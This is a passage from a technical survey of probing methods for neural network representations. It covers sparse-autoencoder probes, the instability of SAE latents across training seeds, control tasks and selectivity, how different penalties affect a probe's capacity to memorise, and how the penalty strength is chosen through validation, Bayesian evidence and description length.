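The sparse-probing test in SAEBench comes closer to isolating the effect of the coordinates. It covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying languages, professions and the sentiment of reviews, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples for each. Karvonen and colleagues averaged each SAE latent over the tokens of a text, selected the $k$ latents whose means differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic probe to them. As a baseline, they also fitted probes to $k$ coordinates of the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, the baseline had an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better.

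This comparison supports the view that individual SAE latents match labelled properties better than individual residual coordinates do. But an SAE with 65,000 latents offers about 28 times as many candidates as the model's 2,304 residual coordinates, which makes it easier to find a good match by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of the success depends on what the SAE learns. They trained three other versions of the SAE at the same size. One kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, another kept the encoder fixed at random values, and the third let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random starting point. These baselines scored 0.69 on SAEBench's sparse-probing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

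The small difference suggests that much of the score comes from having many latents. However, the baselines weren't entirely random. In the third version, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to learn a good deal about the activations. The encoder could also still learn when the decoder was fixed.

| Comparison | Is the probe's penalty the same? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
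| Kantamneni and colleagues: raw activations and latents | No | Number of inputs, nonlinear encoder |
| Karvonen and colleagues: residual coordinates and latents | Yes, the same $k$ | Number of candidates, nonlinear encoder |
| Korznikov and colleagues: partly random and trained SAEs | Yes | How much the SAE learns |

The encoder makes an SAE probe nonlinear in the original activations. A latent can output zero for everything below a threshold, which no linear probe can do. But the latents can also lose information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

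A more complete experiment would fit ridge, lasso and $k$-sparse probes to the raw activations, a randomly rotated copy of them, and the SAE latents. Comparing the sparse probes on the raw and rotated activations would show what the original axes contribute. Comparing penalties on the latents would show how much of the SAE probes' disadvantage comes from sparsity.

A sparse probe can be very accurate even when the SAE hasn't found the right coordinates. Chanin found that, on artificial data, probes with 16 latents detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy in almost every trained SAE, but the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

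### One latent, several training seeds

Retraining an SAE on the same activations with a different random seed can produce different latents. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as shared if the other SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Even by this lenient standard, only 47 to 63 per cent of latents were shared in the five models where the problem was worst. Among the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, only 5 to 11 per cent were shared.

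Delisle and Tan trace the instability of the most important latents to the dominant principal component. These SAEs limited the number of active latents to 64 but did not penalize the size of the activations. One latent can reconstruct the component if it points along it. Two latents that point 78 degrees to either side can also reconstruct it, because their sideways parts cancel. The pair needs activations five times as large in total, but this adds no penalty as long as the extra latent fits within the L0 limit. Different seeds therefore lead to different combinations.

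An L1 penalty increases the loss more for larger activations. When Delisle and Tan applied one to the latents of SAEs trained on GPT-2, the shared proportion of the 50 most important latents rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 per cent. Most of these latents still pointed well away from the component, so the penalty made the combinations more reproducible without replacing them with a single latent.

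In a separate experiment, removing the component before training raised the shared proportion of the most important latents to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models, but the proportion across all latents was still only 44 to 68 per cent.

Penalising the SAE's weights can also make its latents more consistent across seeds. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used a stricter definition of a shared latent that requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match. In a small language model, an L2 penalty on the weights raised the proportion of latents shared across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But it also eliminated most of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, and that training a smaller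 SAE might work as well.

These studies compared directions. The latents that a probe selects for a labelled property could be more stable, but Chanin found that training seeds also affect sparse-probing scores. Four variants of one type of SAE were each trained with three seeds and scored on SAEBench's sparse-probing test using a single latent. A different variant scored highest for each seed.

A claim that one latent represents a property is therefore more convincing if researchers repeat the search in SAEs trained with different seeds. They should compare the latents' activations on the same new examples as well as their directions, because latents with different directions can respond to the same texts. Even if only one SAE contains a suitable latent, the network may still represent the property. Researchers can check whether the property is decodable by training a ridge probe on the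 raw activations.

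## Penalties, accuracy and selectivity

Testing on new examples reveals whether a probe has memorised its training examples, but not whether it has memorised a label for each word, because most words in a test set also occur in the training set. A probe that can identify the word "cat" and has learned that it is a noun will tag it correctly in new sentences, even if the representation contains nothing about parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words.

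### Control tasks

A word type is a distinct word, and a word token is one occurrence of it. To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a random tag out of 45 and used that tag for all of its tokens. "Cat" might become a preposition in every sentence, and "ran" a plural noun. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as in the real task. No network can have learned these labels during its own training, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

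$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Some researchers use the same name for a different control, which shuffles the labels of individual examples. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which probes image generators, shuffles the targets this way and expects accuracy on new examples to stay at chance, because the shuffled targets follow no pattern that a probe could learn. When labels are assigned to word types instead, a probe can apply what it memorized to new examples, because the same words recur.

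The word-type control serves no purpose if no words from the training set recur in the test set. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some probes predicted statistics of short word sequences, and the training and test sets had no sequences in common. The control probe did worse on the test set than guessing the average, so its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

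### What Hewitt and Liang found

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, on about 40,000 sentences of English news text. Besides tagging, they tested whether probes could find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In the control version, each word type had one fixed target, which was either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear and gives a pair of words the score $h_i^\top A\,h_j$, where $A$ is a matrix of weights.

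| Task and probe | Setting | Real task | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging, linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
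| Dependencies, bilinear | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the tagging probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so nearly all of the extra capacity went into memorising. Even the linear probe tagged 71 per cent of the control tokens correctly.

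The rank limit makes each of the 45 tags' weight vectors a combination of ten shared vectors. ELMo's layer has 1,024 neurons, so the limit cuts the number of adjustable weights from about 46,000 to 10,700. Control accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but tagging accuracy fell by only 0.2.

Hewitt and Liang used weight decay as an L2 penalty, with mixed results. In the bilinear probe, a decay of 0.01 raised selectivity by 1.3 points, but control accuracy rose too, so the gain came entirely from higher accuracy on the real task. The gain is also small, given that the paper reports accuracies of both 89.0 and 89.7 for the default bilinear probe. In the probe with a hidden layer, a decay of 0.1 reduced memorisation. Control accuracy fell by 8.7 points, and accuracy on the real task fell by 1.8 points.

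Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, helped the bilinear probe much more than weight decay did, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the hidden-layer tagging probes. Hewitt and Liang found no method that worked over a broad range of settings. Choosing λ by validation accuracy doesn't reliably find a selective probe, because memorising words also raises validation accuracy.

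Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent from its second, but selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and the probe uses a word's identity to choose its tag. According to the accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, the result doesn't confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

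A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.0 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 97.1 per cent on a version of ELMo with untrained layers above the word embeddings. But its selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and 1.6 on the untrained one, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

### How much each penalty lets a probe memorise

Hewitt and Liang tested neither an L1 penalty nor an L0 constraint. Learning theory offers a way to compare the penalties, by asking how well a probe family can fit random labels. Give each of $n$ examples a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 and find the probe whose scores agree with the labels best. The average of this best agreement over many random labellings is the family's Rademacher complexity:

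$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E_\sigma\Bigl[\max_{w}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,(w\cdot h_i)\Bigr].$$

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that this quantity limits how far a probe's error on new data can exceed its training error.

Suppose an L2 constraint limits the length of the weight vector to $W$, and no activation vector is longer than $X$. The best probe points along the average of the vectors $\sigma_ih_i$, so the maximum is $W$ times the length of that average. Because the signs are random, the vectors mostly cancel, and the average has a typical length of at most $X/\sqrt n$. This gives

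$$\mathfrak R\le\frac{WX}{\sqrt n},$$

a result with a computer-checked proof in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025).

Now suppose an L1 constraint limits the sum of absolute weights to $W_1$, and no single activation is larger than $A$. The best probe puts all its weight on the one neuron that happens to agree best with the labels. The largest of $d$ chance agreements grows very slowly with $d$, and the standard bound is

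$$\mathfrak R\le W_1A\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

*On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) tightens the earlier L1 bounds and shows that the bounds for both penalties are close to the best possible.

Whether an L1 or L2 limit leaves less room for memorising depends on how many neurons the probe needs. Take 1,000 examples and 4,096 neurons whose activations are all 1 or −1, so that $A=1$ and $X=64$. A probe with a weight of 1 on a single neuron requires both limits to be at least 1. With both set to 1, the bound is 2.0 for L2 and 0.13 for L1. A weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over all the neurons requires an L1 limit of 64, which raises the L1 bound to 8.6, while the L2 bound stays at 2.0. L1 has the lower bound when the weight is spread evenly over fewer than about 227 neurons.

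The penalty strength λ sets these limits indirectly. A logistic probe with all its weights at zero has an average loss of 0.69, so the fitted probe's loss and penalty can't add up to more than that. The sum of squared weights is therefore at most 0.69/λ under an L2 penalty, and the sum of absolute weights is at most 0.69/λ under an L1 penalty. Doubling λ halves the L1 limit but reduces the L2 limit on the weight vector's length by only 29 per cent.

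Under an L0 constraint, a probe's capacity depends on $k$ and on the number of sets of $k$ neurons it can choose from, because the constraint doesn't limit the size of the weights. The number of sets grows very quickly with $k$, but even choosing a single neuron gives the probe considerable freedom. If each of 4,096 neurons is on or off at random for each example, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them exactly matches the random labels of 12 examples.

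These results concern random labels for individual examples, but a simple model extends them to control tasks. Suppose each representation depends only on the word, and the text contains 10,000 equally common words, each with a random numerical label. An unpenalised regression on $p$ neurons then explains on average $p/9{,}999$ of the variance in the labels, and the same share on new tokens of the same words. That is 41 per cent with 4,096 neurons and 4 per cent with 400 neurons chosen in advance.

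In this model, every principal component explains the same share of the control labels on average, regardless of its variance. An L2 penalty suppresses the low-variance components, which removes much of the probe's ability to memorise. This usually raises selectivity if the real property lies along high-variance components, but can lower it if the property lies along low-variance ones. A sparse penalty raises selectivity most if a few neurons are enough to predict the real property.

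### Chance results with one neuron

It might seem that a probe with $k=1$ has too little capacity to find a pattern in random labels. But someone had to choose the neuron, and the search provides capacity of its own. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of a chance correlation $r$ between two unrelated normal variables:

$$r^2\sim\mathrm{Beta}\Bigl(\tfrac12,\tfrac{n-2}{2}\Bigr).$$

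The distribution is the same if one of the variables is a yes-or-no label. With 200 examples, a typical chance correlation is about 0.07, but the largest among 4,096 unrelated neurons averages about 0.27 by the exact formula (the common approximation $\sqrt{2\ln d/n}$ gives about 0.29). If the two labels are equally common, a threshold on that neuron classifies about 61 per cent of the 200 examples correctly, but it would be right on only half of new examples.

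The problem grows with $k$. In the same setting, the best five neurons together would explain more than a quarter of the variance in random labels. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of the best chance correlation for any number of selected inputs, so researchers can check whether their result exceeds what chance would produce. Real neurons are correlated, so searching them produces weaker chance correlations than searching 4,096 independent ones.

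Keeping the test set out of the search solves this problem. If researchers choose the neuron using all 200 examples before splitting them into training and test sets, the test accuracy will also be about 61 per cent.

A separate test set doesn't remove the effect when labels are attached to words. Suppose a text contains 200 equally common words, and each neuron's activation depends only on the word. The control task then has 200 independent labels, even if the text has a million tokens. The best of 4,096 neurons again classifies about 61 per cent of tokens correctly, and it does equally well on new text because the words are the same. A single-neuron probe can therefore score above chance on a control task, so a real task with few distinct words needs a control even at $k=1$.

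*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares errors of this kind to a well-known neuroscience demonstration, in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show activity because the analysis tested thousands of voxels without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability also has deeper problems, because probes and several other methods can give plausible results even on random networks.

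Researchers can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search many times to find out how well it can score by chance. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, takes the best score over all layers and recomputes that maximum for every shuffle. The equivalent for a sparse probe is to select the neurons again for every shuffle. Reusing the neurons selected for the real labels would make high scores look less likely to occur by chance than they are.

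The compute needed to refit a probe on shuffled labels depends on the penalty. With squared error and a fixed L2 penalty, a probe's predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. *Excess Separability* uses a shortcut of this kind to run 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers in seconds on a laptop. Logistic probes have no such shortcut, and neither do lasso or $k$-sparse probes, because the selected neurons change with the labels.

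Shuffling the labels also shows how much scores vary by chance. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe for telling two kinds of dementia apart had a ROC-AUC of 0.670. Probes with shuffled labels averaged 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.106, and about one in ten did at least as well as the real probe. The real probe's score was therefore weak evidence that the two conditions can be told apart from the recordings.

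### Selectivity under sparse penalties

Direct measurements of selectivity under sparse penalties are scarce. The closest come from Durrani and colleagues, who used elastic-net rankings to find small sets of neurons that support tagging as accurately as the whole network. They measured selectivity with all the neurons and then with only the selected ones. The table gives the results for BERT, with control accuracy calculated from the other two figures.

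| Task | Neurons | Real task | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 9,984 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 14.5 |
| Parts of speech | 400 | 95.9 | 64.2 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags | 9,984 | 92.1 | 86.3 | 5.8 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 92.1 | 65.0 | 27.2 |
| Chunking | 9,984 | 95.0 | 78.7 | 16.3 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 95.0 | 65.8 | 29.2 |
| CCG | 9,984 | 92.2 | 84.8 | 7.3 |
| CCG | 1,500 | 92.4 | 77.3 | 15.1 |

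Selectivity rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, with almost no change in accuracy on the real tasks. A follow-up, *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021), found the same for RoBERTa. Selectivity for semantic tags, for example, rose from 13.8 to 24.5 when the probe kept 500 neurons.

Durrani and colleagues conclude that probes on the selected neurons memorise less. That is probably right, but the comparison favours the real task. The neurons were ranked using the real labels, and the paper doesn't mention ranking them again for the control labels, so the control probe may have used neurons chosen for a different task. In the simple model above, any 400 neurons chosen in advance, by the elastic net or otherwise, would explain only about a tenth as much of the control labels as 4,096 neurons do. Repeating the selection for the control labels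 would show how much of the gain remains.

Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity on small sets of neurons, but they were comparing linear and Gaussian classifiers, not penalties. Cao and colleagues tested their L0 gates on networks with random weights instead of using control tasks.

A random set with the same number of neurons is another useful baseline, and it tests the selection more directly than a control task does. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adjusts an L1 penalty until the probe keeps a chosen number of neurons, refits an L2 probe to them, and compares it with L2 probes on 30 random sets of equal size. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which studies neurons that predict factual errors, also matches the number of neurons the selected set has in each layer. It draws 250 random sets this way for each of seven sizes from 4 to 256 neurons.

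In *NeuroActiSep*, the neurons selected from the Qwen model did no better than the average random set at any set size. Elsewhere, selection helped most clearly when the sets were very small. A sparse probe can thus be accurate and easily pass a shuffled-label test even when its neurons are no better than randomly chosen ones. Its accuracy then supports the claim that the property is decodable, but not that those particular neurons carry it.

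### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to how control tasks are built. A control task gives every word one fixed tag, whereas in real tagging a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. So a look-up table can solve the control task without learning any weights, by returning the tag each word had in the training data and guessing the most common tag for new words.

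They also question why a probe should be judged worse for memorising. Knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words, they argue, and preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at learning those words. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, so they would use the most accurate probe available.

Hewitt and Liang gave an example of how a less selective probe can mislead. Their probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it combined separate signals for plurals and names. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the linear probe makes more mistakes overall, so it is more likely to give a wrong picture of what the representation contains.

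The disagreement is partly about what a probe is for. A probe that predicts part of speech by identifying the word still shows that part of speech can be predicted from the representation, but not that the network computed it from context. For the second claim, word identity is a confound, and a control task gives some idea of how easily the probe could use it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network can make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

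An alternative to control tasks keeps the real labels and replaces the representation with something simpler, such as a fixed embedding of each word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches are equivalent for choosing a probe, provided the control is random.

A different objection comes from an experiment in which the results of a control task contradicted other evidence. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, both on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The prompting method trains a series of vectors that go before the text, so that the frozen model itself produces the tag.

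| Method | GPT-2, real | GPT-2, control | Selectivity | Random, real | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting memorises the most if judged by selectivity on GPT-2, but learns the least if judged by accuracy on the random network, where always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6. Li and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. For all three methods, control accuracy was much lower on the random network than on GPT-2, so it depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

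This is a sound objection to using selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. It is a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which relied on the control task being easier in one layer than in the other. The random network isn't a neutral baseline either. Prompting steers the network's own computation, so it may fail on random weights because there is nothing useful to steer. Li and colleagues say the reason needs further study.

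Low selectivity also doesn't show that a property is missing. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity was negative for two properties of a word's position in the grammatical structure of its sentence, because the word's identity was easier to read than the true labels. But selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training, which suggests that the network was learning something about them.

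Control tasks remain useful for catching false positives. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used nonlinear probes to predict an object's colour, and counted a probe as correct if the right colour was among its top ten predictions. Six models scored at least 0.82, and all six would have counted as successes without the control. But there were only about eight colours, and the control probes scored as high or higher. One model scored 0.824 on the real task and 0.882 on the control.

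Word types aren't always the right basis for a control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that such controls don't apply to its letter-counting probes, because identifying the token doesn't give a probe the count unless it can also read the characters. For other properties, a better control may be one based on the specific shortcut that worries the researchers.

### Which penalty the control probe should have

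Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to check for a shortcut based on position. They copied activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Some activations led to the right answer, and L2-penalised logistic probes predicted which ones. Since activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, a probe could do well just by detecting position.

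One control gave every position a random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls, so the probes detect more than position. The exception was one task in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the real probe scored 0.524, slightly below the control with random position labels.

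Each real probe used a penalty strength chosen from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000, based only on training questions, and the control probes used the same value. The EEG protocol likewise used $C=1$ for both real and shuffled labels. Keeping the penalty strength the same shows how much the probe that produced the real result could have memorised.

Reusing the real task's λ for the control probe doesn't show how easily a linear probe in general could have learned the control labels. A λ that suits the real task may be far too strong for arbitrary labels, which depend on low-variance components as much as on any others. The control probe would then underfit, and selectivity would be higher than if each probe had its own best λ. Tuning λ separately is therefore the stricter test when a study compares how easy two kinds of information are to read, as Hewitt and Liang do to explain the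 ELMo layers. If the real probe is sparse, a control with the same $k$ should also select its own neurons.

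## How the penalty strength is chosen

If a probe measures how much information a representation holds about a property, λ should affect only how good the measurement is. Pimentel and colleagues defend this view with an argument from information theory. Write $T$ for the property and $R$ for the representation. The Shannon mutual information between them is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property $T$, in bits. $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the representation $R$ and can do any calculation on it, so the definition does not involve a probe.

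A probe that assigns a probability to each label has an average logarithmic loss of at least $H(T\mid R)$ on new examples, and the excess measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. $H(T)$ minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the information $R$ contains about $T$, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a penalty is useful only if it lowers the loss on new examples. For each representation, Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained 50 neural networks with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

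Their results show how hard this information is to measure. The language model BERT gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, and the word can be identified from that vector. BERT's vectors must therefore hold at least as much information about parts of speech as those of fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Yet in Turkish, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the best probe on fastText left 0.23. The BERT probe, trained on about 38,000 words, therefore missed at least 0.13 bits of the information in BERT's vectors.

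### Information that a probe can use

An encrypted document has as much Shannon information about its topic as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. For the same reason, no layer of a network can hold more information than the text it processes. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) concludes that Shannon information is the wrong target, since a network can do useful work by making information easier to extract.

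Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this idea a formal definition. For a probe family $\mathcal V$, let $H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$ be the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ the lowest loss without the representation. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R).$$

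If the family contains every possible probe, this equals the Shannon information. For linear probes with squared error, it is the variance explained.

A limit on the weights makes the family smaller. Suppose a label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one neuron's activation equals $y$. The Shannon information is 1 bit. A logistic probe whose weight is at most $W$ gives the correct label a probability of at most $1/(1+e^{-W})$, so the usable information is

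$$1-\log_2(1+e^{-W}).$$

This is 0.99 bits for $W=5$, 0.55 for $W=1$ and 0.07 for $W=0.1$, although the probe classifies every example correctly each time.

The type of limit matters as much as its size. Each representation in the table completely determines the label, so the Shannon information is always 1 bit. Either the length of the weight vector (L2) or the sum of the absolute weights (L1) is limited to 1.

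| Representation | Usable bits, L2 limit | Usable bits, L1 limit |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron equal to $y$ | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Four neurons, each equal to $y$ | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Four neurons, each equal to $y/2$ | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Copying a signal makes it more usable under L2 but not under L1. The third representation is the first one rotated, with three silent neurons added. This change doesn't affect the usable information under L2 but reduces it under L1.

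Xu and colleagues proved that usable information is easier to estimate when the predictive family has low Rademacher complexity. Limiting the family more tightly therefore makes the measurement more reliable, but it leaves less information to measure.

Hewitt and colleagues used the idea to test which ELMo layer best represents parts of speech, a question that selectivity had reopened. They trained one probe on the word embedding alone and another on the embedding joined to the layer's activations, then subtracted the first score from the second. The difference measures only what the layer adds to the embedding. Subtracting the embedding's score from that of a probe trained on the layer alone had given 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The new method narrowed the gap, giving 0.22 bits for the first layer and 0.20 for the second.

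One view treats the probe family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, which researchers should choose for reasons outside the theory. If the hypothesis is that ten neurons are enough to encode the property, $k=10$ is part of the question, and tuning $k$ for accuracy would change it. A penalty that only makes up for a shortage of examples isn't part of the hypothesis, so researchers need a criterion for choosing λ.

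### Validation accuracy

Researchers usually choose the λ that gives the highest accuracy on validation examples, which favors probes that predict well on new data of the same kind. After choosing λ this way, Gao and colleagues refit each probe on the training and validation examples together. They multiply λ by the number of training examples divided by the combined number, about 0.8, to keep the penalty the same relative to the summed loss.

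Cross-validation takes less computation with ridge regression, because the leave-one-out errors can be calculated from one fit per λ. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which examines what probes for place and time reveal about language models, uses this method. If $e_i$ is the probe's error on example $i$, and $H_{ii}$ is how much the prediction for that example changes per unit change in its own label, the error would have been $e_i/(1-H_{ii})$ had the example been left out of training (apart from details of centring). But leaving out one example at a time is a poor test if near-duplicates remain in the training data.

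Accuracy can be too coarse to separate neighbouring values of λ. Suppose two equally good probes disagree on 10 of 200 validation examples. The difference in their accuracies then has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so chance decides which λ scores higher. The logarithmic loss uses more information because it also depends on the confidence of each prediction. In simulations with another type of classifier in *Ridge Fusion in Statistical Learning* (2013), choosing the penalty by validation likelihood gave fewer errors than choosing it by validation error rate.

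Validation examples also can't reveal problems that appear only on different data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), L2-penalised logistic probes were trained to detect true statements in textbook-style medical text. On the style furthest from the textbooks, probes that used the difference between class means had a ROC-AUC 0.070 higher on average than the logistic probes. The paper attributes this gap to the L2 penalty tying the probe too closely to the textbook data. It is at least as likely that the penalty was too weak, since strengthening an L2 penalty on unstandardised activations turns the probe towards the difference in means. A λ chosen on text in the target style might have been larger.

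### Bayesian evidence

An L2 penalty is equivalent to a prior belief about the weights. With a summed logistic loss, a penalty of $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ corresponds to a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/(2\lambda)$ for each weight. The Bayesian evidence is the probability that this prior gives to the observed labels, averaged over all weight vectors:

$$p(y\mid h,\lambda)=\int p(y\mid h,w)\,p(w\mid\lambda)\,dw.$$

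The evidence for a given λ is high when many plausible probes, not just the best one, would have predicted the labels. Suppose 100 passages are labelled by whether they are French, and their activation vectors are at right angles to each other. A linear probe can fit any labels perfectly, but random weights predict each label with probability ½, so the evidence is $2^{-100}$ for every λ. Now suppose instead that all French passages have the same activations $u$ and all others have $-u$. A probe can again fit the labels perfectly, but now half of all weight vectors get every label right, and the evidence approaches ½ as the penalty weakens.

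*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) uses model evidence to choose both the type of probe and its penalty, separately for each representation. Across 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than pretrained ones. The paper also plots the evidence against the penalty strength for linear probes on BERT's representations of German words. When the penalty was too weak, the evidence fell and the gap between training and test loss widened. None of the test words appeared in the training data, so this gap also reflects any memorising of words.

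They then gave every weight in a linear part-of-speech probe its own penalty strength and used the evidence to set them all. The strengths formed two groups, and the penalties in one group were so strong that they effectively set their weights to zero. This happened with all four representations they tried, and most strongly with random vectors. L2 penalties can therefore produce a sparse probe if each weight has its own penalty strength.

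However, the zeros don't reliably identify irrelevant neurons. Immer and colleagues made the calculation manageable with an approximation that ignores correlations between the weights, and these correlations are strong when neurons are nearly copies of each other. Separate penalties also make the result depend on the neuron axes, as an L1 penalty does.

Choosing the penalty by evidence requires no validation set. But *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) shows that evidence can favour settings that underfit or overfit, and can even be negatively correlated with performance on new data. Evidence measures how well the prior predicts all the labels, including the first few, when the probe has learned almost nothing. Lotfi partly addresses this by scoring only the later examples, after the model has learned from the earlier ones.

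### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver also needs the probe, so the total number of bits depends on both how well the probe predicts the labels and how hard it is to specify or learn.

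Their variational code sends the probe explicitly. Instead of exact weights, it uses a distribution β over weights, and compares it with a prior α that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{w\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2 p_w(y_i\mid h_i).$$

The first term is the code length of the probe, which is short when the weights stay close to the prior or need little precision. The second is the code length of the labels given the probe.

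The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without compression, and both sides train the same probe on them. That probe encodes the labels up to 0.2 per cent of the data, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on in steps that roughly double. If there are $K$ possible labels and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the length is

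$$t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2p_i(y_j\mid h_j).$$

A probe that learns quickly from few examples gets a short code.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, with real tags and with a random tag for each word. The table gives results for a probe with two hidden layers. Without compression, the labels would take more than 5 million bits.

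| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to encode. The variational code gave the same order of layers for both tasks. It also removed unneeded parts of the probe during training. For layer 1, it kept 664 of the 1,024 input neurons and 90 of the 2,000 hidden units for the real tags, but 824 and 532 for the random ones.

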